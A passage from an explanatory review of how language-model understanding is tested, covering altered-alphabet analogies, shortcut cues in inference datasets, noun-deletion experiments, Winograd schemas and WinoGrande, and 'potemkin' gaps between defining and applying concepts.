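Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference, so GPT-4 was not relying on familiar runs of numbers, at least for the rules that still make sense with symbols. Its performance dropped when the gap was moved. In the original grids the gap is always the last entry, and a system trained to predict the next piece of text can fill it by continuing the sequence. GPT-4 could say where the gap was, so it hadn't overlooked it. The drop shows that its method depended on the layout, but not whether it had worked out the rule and then failed to apply it in the middle of a grid. The story results are less certain because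 there were only 18 stories.

### Could GPT-4 reason, or could it not count?

Webb and colleagues replied that the altered alphabets test something besides analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025) argues that solving these problems requires finding each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two letters in the new alphabet only 10.8% of the time, and it got 21.7% of the analogies right when it had to answer directly. When it could write and run short programs, it did about as well as people. It used the programs to look up the letters' positions without being told to. The same version scored 22.5% when told not to run code, so the improvement came from running code.

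The improvement was uneven. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint of the reply lists the errors by type, which implies that GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 problems. It solved all ten of the simplest "next letter" problems, but failed all 20 that involved repairing a sequence with one letter out of place. Sixteen of those 20 answers followed a simpler rule that fitted the example, so they were wrong mainly because the researchers considered a different rule best. GPT-4 performed nearly the same on a freshly shuffled alphabet, which rules out its having memorised the published problems.

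Lewis and Mitchell don't accept that counting is necessary. To see that "e" follows "l" in the new alphabet, you only have to look at what comes after "l", which GPT-4 could do almost perfectly. They add that Hofstadter's puzzles were never meant to involve arithmetic. This is a good answer for problems that move one place along the alphabet, but a weaker one for problems that move two places, which made up half of Webb and colleagues' set and which Lewis and Mitchell left out of their simplest problems.

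The two sides' results are compatible. Answering at once, GPT-4 could not solve problems in the altered alphabets as reliably as in the familiar one, but those tests don't show which part of the task it failed at. When it could use code to look up positions reliably, it found and applied at least the simpler rules, so it was not just reciting the alphabet. But that result applies only to GPT-4 with a tool, and Webb and colleagues did not try the tool on the symbol alphabets.

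### Newer models

Most published results on the altered alphabets are for GPT-4 and older models. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on them. These results are limited evidence about the best models of late 2026, which routinely work through a problem before answering and can run code. GPT-4 already matched people when it could run code, so newer models would probably do at least as well.

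Models do well on other analogies. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that write out their reasoning scored between 83% and 91% on analogy questions. In Liu and colleagues' study, raters preferred the answers of five of the six models to people's, though by less than a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. This advantage came mostly from weak answers given by a minority of people, and it disappeared when the researchers compared only the most common answers. Neither study controlled for familiar material, as the altered alphabets did, although more than half of the models' answers in Liu and colleagues' study were ones that no person had given.

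The models probably don't find these answers by the arithmetic that gave "queen". Liu and colleagues looked for parallelograms in the internal vectors of four of the models, and found that these vectors predicted people's ratings much less well than the GloVe vectors did.

Smaller models still show signs of relying on familiar sequences. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two open models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two worked examples, both could usually replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, but they had much more trouble replacing the first letter with the previous one. On the second task, one of the models, Gemma, copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time. Both rules move one step along the alphabet, but people seldom write the alphabet backwards.

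## Sentence tests: inference pairs and ambiguous pronouns

Synonym questions, similarity ratings and most analogies use single words or short phrases. Whole sentences should be harder to handle by association, because their meaning also depends on word order and grammar, which methods like LSA ignore.

In the 2010s, researchers relied heavily on two kinds of sentence test. In an inference test, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. In a pronoun test, the system works out what a word like "it" or "they" refers to. The pronoun test is especially relevant here because its designers tried to make word association useless for finding the answer.

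### Answering without the first sentence

The two sentences in an inference pair are called the premise and the hypothesis. If the premise is true, the right answer is "entailment" when the hypothesis must also be true, "contradiction" when it must be false, and "neutral" when it could be either.

The largest collections came from crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. For the Stanford collection, SNLI, workers saw a photograph's caption and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three answers. A later collection, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. Together the two collections contain almost a million pairs.

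Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example in which the caption was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." These are the hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | entailment |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | neutral |
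| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradiction |

A reader who never saw the caption could make a good guess at all three answers. A vague phrase like "at least three people" is a safe way to write something true. Captions leave out details like the woman's reason for selling sticks. The easiest way to contradict a sentence is to add "not".

Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to answer from the hypothesis alone, using only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It got 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI right. Always giving the most common answer would get about 35%.

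To find the words that predicted the answers, they used pointwise mutual information, Turney's measure for synonyms, but calculated it between a word and an answer instead of between two words. "Outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" were associated with entailment, "tall", "sad" and "because" with neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction. Sleeping rules out almost any activity in a photograph, and many of the photographs were of dogs, which a writer could contradict by mentioning a cat instead. The instructions may have encouraged some of these word choices, because they included a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment.

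Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, independently ran the same experiment on ten collections. On six of them, their classifier scored higher than it would have by always giving the most common answer, with 69% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI. On one collection, it scored 86.6% from the hypothesis alone, while the best published system, which used both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

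On another collection, the classifier did no better than chance, although a person might have done well from the hypotheses alone. The premises were sentences such as "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and each hypothesis replaced the pronoun with a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". Anyone who knows about dogs can guess that this reading is right without seeing the premise. So a good score from the hypothesis alone can come from knowledge of the world or from the writers' habits. On SNLI and MultiNLI, most of the score more likely comes from habits, because the hypotheses contain telltale words.

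The leading systems of the time were also given the premise, so they might not have relied on these cues. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by dividing SNLI's test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading systems scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the system relied on the same cues. But a system that used only those cues would have failed nearly all the items in the second group, so this one must also have answered many of them by comparing the two sentences.

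Deleting the easy items can replace one cue with another. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a cue for those. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers also did well on model-written pairs when given only the hypothesis. A classifier trained on one model's pairs did much better on another model's pairs than on SNLI, so the models probably share some writing patterns.

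### Shared words and missing nouns

Other cues depend on both sentences. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A system could get this right by noticing that every word of the hypothesis is already in the premise, without working out who paid whom. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built control items for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it:

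| Rule | Premise | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All the words are in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| The words also form an unbroken run | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The run is also a complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training on the MultiNLI pairs favored the broadest rule. When the rule applied, it gave the right answer 89% of the time (2,158 pairs right and 261 wrong).

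McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from templates. Every pair fitted one of the rules, but the hypothesis followed from the premise in only half of them. They tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The systems were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed, but when it didn't, they scored below 10% in most cases, where guessing would get 50%. BERT never rejected the inference from "The judge called the lawyer" to "The lawyer called the judge".

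Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers made about the same number of mistakes on both kinds of pair, so they were probably not using the rules.

BERT did well on grammar tests that require telling subjects from objects, so an inability to do that didn't cause its failure. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs of the same kinds to its training, it did very well on the controls. They then left some kinds out of the training to see whether BERT could still handle them. Sometimes it could. But it scored 0% on passive sentences where the hypothesis did follow, probably because the hypothesis didn't follow in any of the passives left in the added pairs, and BERT had learned that pattern as a new shortcut.

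Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleted words until the sentences hardly made sense. Without nouns, one MultiNLI premise reads "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis "Every single is a". BERT correctly labelled this pair a contradiction. Removing nouns lowered its score on the whole test from 83.7% to 69.8%, still about twice what guessing would get. A version of BERT trained on pairs without nouns scored 80.7% on intact pairs.

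Some of those answers may be legitimate, because "not all are" conflicts with "every single is" whatever the missing nouns were. To find out whether the collection was at fault, Talman and colleagues repeated the test on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose writers had to produce hypotheses that a current model got wrong. ANLI has three rounds of increasing difficulty. On the first, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, fell from 73.8% to 43.7% when the nouns were removed. On the other two, it fell to 36.0% and 32.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

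These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The systems had trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs by the same kinds of writers who wrote the test, so they could learn those writers' habits. Today's large language models usually answer from a short instruction, without special training on the task, but their training text comes from across the internet and may include the test items.

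### Deleting the nouns again in 2026

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, two of the same researchers, repeated the deletion tests on eight large models. They wanted to find out whether these models also keep much of their score when the nouns are deleted and, if so, whether they have memorised the items or use cues that survive the deletion.

Since the models start from different scores, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

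share kept = (score after deletion − chance) ÷ (score before deletion − chance)

For example, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% on MultiNLI and 68.5% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 55.6 to 35.2 percentage points, 63% of its original size.

Some models also reacted to damaged sentences by giving the same answer almost every time. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave one answer to 96% of the MultiNLI items. Where the researchers could see how strongly a model favoured each answer, they subtracted the average for that answer, which removed any constant preference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its advantage before this correction and 49% after it.

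Here are the results, with RoBERTa for comparison:

| Model | MultiNLI score | Share kept without nouns | ANLI score | Share kept without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
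| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept much more on MultiNLI than on ANLI. Size made little difference, as the two OLMo models show. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. But the researchers tested it on only 400 items from each collection and couldn't correct for its preferences, so it is unclear whether reasoning was the cause.

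Having seen the test passages in training doesn't explain the difference between the collections. OLMo's developers publish its training text, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the text of an earlier version for passages from the tests. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 21% of those from MultiNLI. If having seen the text helped, the models should have coped better on ANLI. Within each collection, the four models the researchers ran themselves lost about as much on premises that appeared in the text as on the rest.

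To rule out memory altogether, the researchers made 368 new pairs. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, and two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses. Half of these hypotheses followed MultiNLI's instructions and examples. For the rest, the instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers then labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers dropped any pair that drew a disagreement or a complaint. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without the cues, along with 52 pairs from revisions of Wikipedia articles.

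| | MultiNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Score on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Share kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their score on the MultiNLI-style pairs than on the other pairs when the nouns were deleted. The reverse was true for all seven models tested on the version that left only nouns and verbs. That version removes "not", "no" and "never", which carry many of MultiNLI's cues. No model could have seen these pairs before, so the models must have been using the cues.

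But the models also scored 93–98% on the intact pairs without the cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore argue that a high score on MultiNLI neither confirms nor refutes that a model understands the sentences. Understanding is enough for such a score, they argue, but isn't necessary for one. They think understanding is better seen as a matter of degree, and that deletion tests are most useful for finding out what a particular collection can distinguish.

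This seems right about MultiNLI. The scores on the new pairs are better, though not conclusive, evidence that the models can draw inferences. The instructions ruled out known cues in the hypothesis, but not shortcuts based on words the two sentences share. With the nouns removed, the models still kept 37% to 57% of their advantage on these pairs, so either some cues remained or the other words were enough for a fair inference. The pairs were also easy, since the researchers had removed the doubtful ones, and most had only one volunteer's label.

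Models can also answer from what they already know. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five models on yes-or-no medical questions that came with passages of evidence. Without the passages, the models kept 64–89% of their advantage over guessing. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the more common answer, so the models were probably using medical knowledge. This is a shortcut in a test of whether a model can use evidence, but not in a test of medical knowledge.

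### When doctors deliver the mail

A model can also rely on what is plausible instead of working out a sentence's grammar. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a reader who ignores the word order can still guess that the dog did the chasing. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) compared such sentences with others that had the same structure but an unlikely meaning, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail".

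The researchers made the sentences harder by nesting more clauses. In "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", which has two nested clauses, the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. The hardest sentences had six nested clauses. The test had 360 sentences and 9,720 questions about who did what and what led to what. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all recent models at the time, and versions of each that reasoned before answering.

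Without reasoning, the models did about equally well on likely and unlikely sentences with one or two nested clauses. As the nesting got deeper, all scores fell, but they fell further for unlikely sentences. The difference was greatest on questions about what someone or something did, where the models averaged 79% on likely sentences and 51% on unlikely ones. On questions about the consequences of an action, they did slightly better on unlikely sentences (20% against 15%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations had led the models to wrong answers.

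Reasoning removed most of the difference between likely and unlikely sentences in at least one model. On the easiest questions about sentences with six nested clauses, Claude scored 81% on likely sentences and 43% on unlikely ones without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 95% and 92%. So Claude could follow the grammar when it reasoned first, but relied on plausibility when it answered immediately. But reasoning didn't always help. On some simple questions, such as how many characters a sentence mentioned, models found the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one.

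The two sets of sentences differ in more than plausibility. The researchers made the unlikely ones by giving each character another's typical verbs, which produced strings like "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated". Rare verbs and piled-up prepositions would make a sentence harder even if its meaning were likely. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is reasonable, but it means the study can't separate a model's expectations about doctors and mailmen from its familiarity with certain phrases.

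The study also can't show whether people behave differently, because its 24 volunteers each read one sentence, which left only three readers per sentence. On the likely sentences, their scores fell from 83% to 67% and then 39% as the nesting deepened, but rose to 72% at the deepest level. This uneven pattern probably reflects the small numbers. Other research shows that people make similar mistakes. McCoy and colleagues describe an experiment with the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some readers said afterwards that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence doesn't say so.

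### Twin sentences

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a pronoun test that he hoped would measure understanding better than the Turing test. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the original example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell the history of the test, which two of them helped create, in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

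A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, but in which the pronoun refers to different things. The best-known one was in Levesque's first paper:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

People know that an object won't fit into a container if the object is too large or the container is too small. So "it" refers to the trophy in one sentence and the suitcase in the other.

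A program that always picks the noun closer to the pronoun picks "suitcase" both times and gets one of the two sentences right. So does any program that ignores the word that changes, because it must give the same answer to both sentences. Choosing the noun that occurs more often with the changed word probably works no better here, because "large suitcase" and "small suitcase" are both ordinary phrases, while people less often describe trophies by size. The test used one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so these programs should score about 50%.

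The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words appear together. In Levesque's example, a race car zoomed by a school bus "because it was going so fast". "Race car" and "fast" often appear together, so a program could choose the race car without understanding the sentence. Another rule excluded pairs in which the changed word made sense with only one of the nouns. If the nouns are "women" and "pills", for example, "pregnant" can only describe the women.

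Sentences that meet all these conditions are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection, produced about three pairs an hour. He abandoned a pair about Tom's books being full of mistakes because "some of them are quite foolish" fits mistakes much better than books. The standard version of the test has only 273 sentences.

### How association got back in

Even experts who were trying to avoid associations wrote some sentences that contained them. In 2018, Trichelair and colleagues found that simple patterns were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees. In another, Joe has sold his house, bought a new one, and will be "moving out of it" on Thursday. When Kocijan and colleagues searched Google in 2021, it reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his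 old house" and two for the same phrase with "new".

But these sentences can't explain a high score. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average 155 out of 273, or 57%. For several years, programs did no better. At the only public contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of 60 related pronoun questions.

Language models brought association back in another form. In 2018, Trinh and Le replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and had their models estimate which version of the sentence was more probable. In the trophy example, the models compare "because the trophy is too large" with "because the suitcase is too large", each after the rest of the sentence. The rule against counting was meant for programs that check how often two words or a short phrase appear on the web, but a language model's estimate depends on all the words together, including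 "doesn't fit in". Its training text contains many remarks about things that were too big for a box, a car or a doorway, so it can rate the right version as more probable even if that text never mentions a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase.

Trinh and Le's method scored 63.8%. GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019, and BERT reached about 72% after extra training on similar questions. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the measure of association the test's designers originally had in mind was much too simple.

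### WinoGrande's filter

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to restore the difficulty with a much larger collection and an automatic filter. They had crowd workers write twin sentences on random topics to avoid repetition. Other workers rejected questions that were ambiguous or solvable by word association, leaving about 53,000 of the 77,000.

The filter was meant to find patterns that people would miss. The researchers gave RoBERTa some training on 6,000 of the questions, which they then set aside, and used it to turn each of the others into a vector. The filter then repeated these steps:

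1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, to choose the answer from the vector.
2. Have each classifier answer the questions it hadn't trained on.
3. Find the questions that at least 75% of the classifiers that tried them got right, and remove up to 500 of the easiest.

It stopped when there were fewer than 500 to remove. By then, roughly three quarters of the questions were gone, leaving 12,282.

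In one of the removed pairs, a monkey enjoys some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. No single word reveals the answer, since "exciting" doesn't go with balls more than with blocks. But the sentence says something good about the balls and something bad about the blocks, so a system only has to match good with good and bad with bad. In one of the pairs that were kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more time in the other.

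The best system, based on RoBERTa, scored 79.1% on the filtered questions, compared with 94% for people. Given only the words around the blank that replaced the pronoun, it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

The 15-point gap between RoBERTa and people is partly a result of the filter, which removed questions that were easy to answer from RoBERTa's vectors and so was bound to lower RoBERTa's score more than a person's. The filter also sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, leaving about a third of the remaining questions unpaired. On those questions, a rule that ignored the changed word was no longer guaranteed to score 50%.

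According to a footnote, RoBERTa scored no better than chance on the filtered test when it was trained on only the 9,248 filtered questions reserved for training. When it was trained on about 10,000 questions from the full collection, it scored 75%. The number of questions was nearly the same, so RoBERTa must have learned most from the questions the filter had rejected. Those questions may be clearer examples of how the task works. Or the filter may have left weaker versions of their patterns in the test, which RoBERTa could use once it had learned them from the obvious cases.

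### Passing the test

WinoGrande also gave researchers the training data they needed to pass the original test. RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the test's 273 sentences after training on WinoGrande but not on the sentences themselves. Two groups of people had scored 92.1% and 96.5%.

The same training also raised RoBERTa's score on a different task, choosing the cause or effect of an event, from 86.4% to 90.6%. That suggests it had learned something useful beyond pronouns. But Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that the older tests might contain the same hidden patterns as the questions the filter had removed. If so, the scores overstate RoBERTa's common sense.

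In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) attribute the apparent progress to lenient scoring, patterns left in the questions, and knowledge that models had picked up from their huge training texts. Kocijan and colleagues report that scores dropped significantly when Elazar's group changed the task, the training and the scoring to correct for these. The systems Elazar's group studied had all been trained specifically on the task, so the results don't apply directly to models that answer from an instruction alone.

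Scores on twin sentences depend on whether credit is given for each sentence or only for complete pairs. If the two sentences in each pair have different answers, a program that always picks the nearer noun scores 50% by sentence and zero by pair. A system that gets 90% of the sentences right might get as few as 80% of the pairs right.

Newer models do well on WinoGrande without thousands of training examples. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a 2023 result of 87.5% for GPT-4 with only a few examples in its prompt, and the best models of late 2026 would very probably do better. But the original Winograd sentences have been on the web for more than a decade, and articles have quoted the one about the trophy hundreds of times, so we learn little from a new model's score on them.

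### What the twins ruled out

The twin design mostly worked as Levesque intended. Simple counting and rules about word order scored far below humans, and no system passed the test for eight years. When RoBERTa passed, researchers could be confident that it wasn't just picking the nearer noun or the one that usually goes with "large". A high score on SNLI justified much less confidence, because a classifier could get two thirds of the answers right without seeing the premise.

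But ruling out those shortcuts didn't show that RoBERTa reasoned about sizes and containers. According to Kocijan and colleagues, the designers had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a machine would have to use it too. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in a 2011 email that the contest would lead engineers to find clever ways of solving one narrow problem without making progress on understanding.

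Kocijan and colleagues go further and say there is little evidence that language models can use common sense consistently. They were writing about much weaker models than those of 2026, and the fresh inference pairs are some evidence against their claim. But their argument about the test doesn't depend on how good the models are. A system could have learned what happens when a trophy is too big for a suitcase only as a fact about sentences. It could then choose the right noun and still be unable to plan how to pack a suitcase.

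In 2013, several researchers suggested that a system should also have to explain its choice. The test's designers decided against this because they had no clear way to score the explanations. Later collections included explanations, and models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick the correct explanation from a list.

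## Defining a concept and applying it

Explanations are hard to score, but teachers regularly score one kind, the definition. A pupil who can define a haiku can usually also recognise one and write one, so teachers seldom test all three skills.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that when a language model explains a concept correctly, we can't safely infer that it can apply the concept. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line verse with the last word of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and the second and fourth in "frost" and "lost". GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft", but when asked whether "soft" rhymes with "out", it correctly said no. "Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost"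 and "lost", so the model may have matched the wrong lines.

Mancoridis and colleagues call failures like this "potemkins", after the Potemkin villages, which were elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

### Why a definition is enough for people

In this framework, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rules that separate haikus from other poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that takes any relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a proposed definition, and returns 1 if the text is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and a person who has it understands the concept.

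Nobody can check a person's verdict on every possible poem. Teachers manage with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of texts for which this holds:

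if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, no person can get all the keystone questions right without understanding the concept. Suppose that people only ever had the first three of these ideas about haikus:

| | "Three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct idea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "The middle line has eight" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
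| "Any three short lines" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A machine | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The definition in the first column is a keystone on its own, because only the person who understands accepts it. The 5-7-5 poem is not a keystone, because someone who thinks any three short lines will do also accepts it. The machine accepts both the correct definition and the 5-8-5 poem, which no person in the table does. A tester who asked only about the definition would wrongly conclude that the machine understands the concept. Asking about the 5-8-5 poem would have shown that it doesn't, but either question is enough to test a person, so the tester had no reason to prefer the poem.

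Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystones are a valid test for machines if machines have the same possible interpretations of a concept as people. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For example, a machine might treat every line of a haiku as having six syllables. No person misunderstands haikus this way, but asking the machine for a definition would still reveal the error. Such unusual misunderstandings undermine a test only if a machine can have them and still pass. The researchers set out to measure how often that happens.

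### Thirty-two concepts

They asked seven models to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as the haiku, nine came from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and 11 were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them, or all but 13. If a model had defined a concept correctly, they looked at how well it did on three tasks:

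- Classifying: the model says whether an example is a true instance of the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists voted on whether each post showed a particular bias.
- Generating: the model writes a new example that meets extra conditions. A literary example might have to be about gratitude, start with a one-syllable word and include the word "gravity".
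- Editing: the model changes an example so that it becomes an instance of the concept or stops being one, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The paper gives failure rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The models got about 28% of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong. Guessing would get half of them wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing, which gives the 0.55. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, and Qwen2-VL did worst.

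The rates also varied by subject. This table gives plain percentages of wrong answers, with the figures for each subject averaged over the seven models:

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All concepts | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Models had the most trouble classifying examples of the biases, but the least trouble generating them. To generate an example, a model had to illustrate two biases and avoid a third, and the psychologists usually accepted the result. Stock examples from psychology websites would have helped, but a model with no understanding of the biases would still have struggled. Classification was probably harder because the Reddit posts were difficult to judge. In one, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive about her phone,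 and psychologists had to decide whether he shows "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives. A model could understand the term and still classify the post differently from the psychologists.

In game theory, the models were good at classifying examples but bad at generating them. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task. One task was to construct a three-by-three game with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone who understood Pareto optimality perfectly might still need several attempts to build this game, so some of these failures may come from poor arithmetic or planning.

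### Models that mark their own work

A model that fails these tasks might have a consistent but mistaken idea of the concept, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it might have no stable idea of it. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write true and false examples of each concept, and then asked them in a separate query whether each example was a true one.

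The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, and the paper's score of 0.22 is twice that rate. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, almost never contradicted itself, while GPT-4o did about a third of the time. The rate was about 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models at using the concepts. Gemini 2.0 contradicted itself only about 5% of the time but failed 41% of the generation tasks, so inconsistency can't be the main cause of every model's failures.

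The researchers also devised an automated test that works for any subject with exam questions:

1. Ask a model a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Have it write five more questions about the same concept and answer them.
3. Have it rewrite its answers to include a subtle error.
4. Ask the same model to grade the answers, and count a failure whenever it rejects an original answer or accepts an altered one.

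The models failed about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either mistake shows a misunderstanding. But the test misses any wrong answer that the model approves. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

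This lower bound may not hold. The model was instructed to accept an answer only if everything in it, including the reasoning, was correct, so it might reject a good answer because of an unrelated detail. It might also miss a subtle error through careless proofreading, as people often do with concepts they understand.

### Would people do better?

The study's main gap is that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this only with selected examples. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, though its author would still expect people to make fewer mistakes than the models did. The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, and it halves all of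 them to compensate. But the researchers had doubled only the rate for classifying, so the post understates the failure rates for generating and editing.

What Mancoridis and colleagues accept as enough to show that a person understands a concept has also varied. In the conference version of their paper, they say that someone who can define a haiku and give a few examples has understood it, but their experiment asked only for the definition. To address this, they simulated a stricter test in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that passing it made later success only slightly more likely. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right. A student who gets 90% of such questions right would get ten in a row right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

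The framework also treats every wrong answer as a sign of a wrong interpretation, even when the answer is just a slip. A poet who counts "every" as three syllables instead of two hasn't misunderstood what a haiku is.

These objections cast more doubt on the failure rates than on the argument, which needs only clear cases of a model passing an exam and then failing at something that anyone who passed could do. The ABAB verse looks like such a case, though a careless person might make the same mistake. The failure rates are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Current models, which reason before answering and can run code to check a table of payoffs, would very probably do much better on the game theory tasks.

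*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the gap between stating and applying depends heavily on the test. It tested whether models that can say what a character in a story knows or believes can also use this to predict and judge the character's behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. On another set, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions. Further training closed part of the gap, so at least that part was not a fixed limit of the models.

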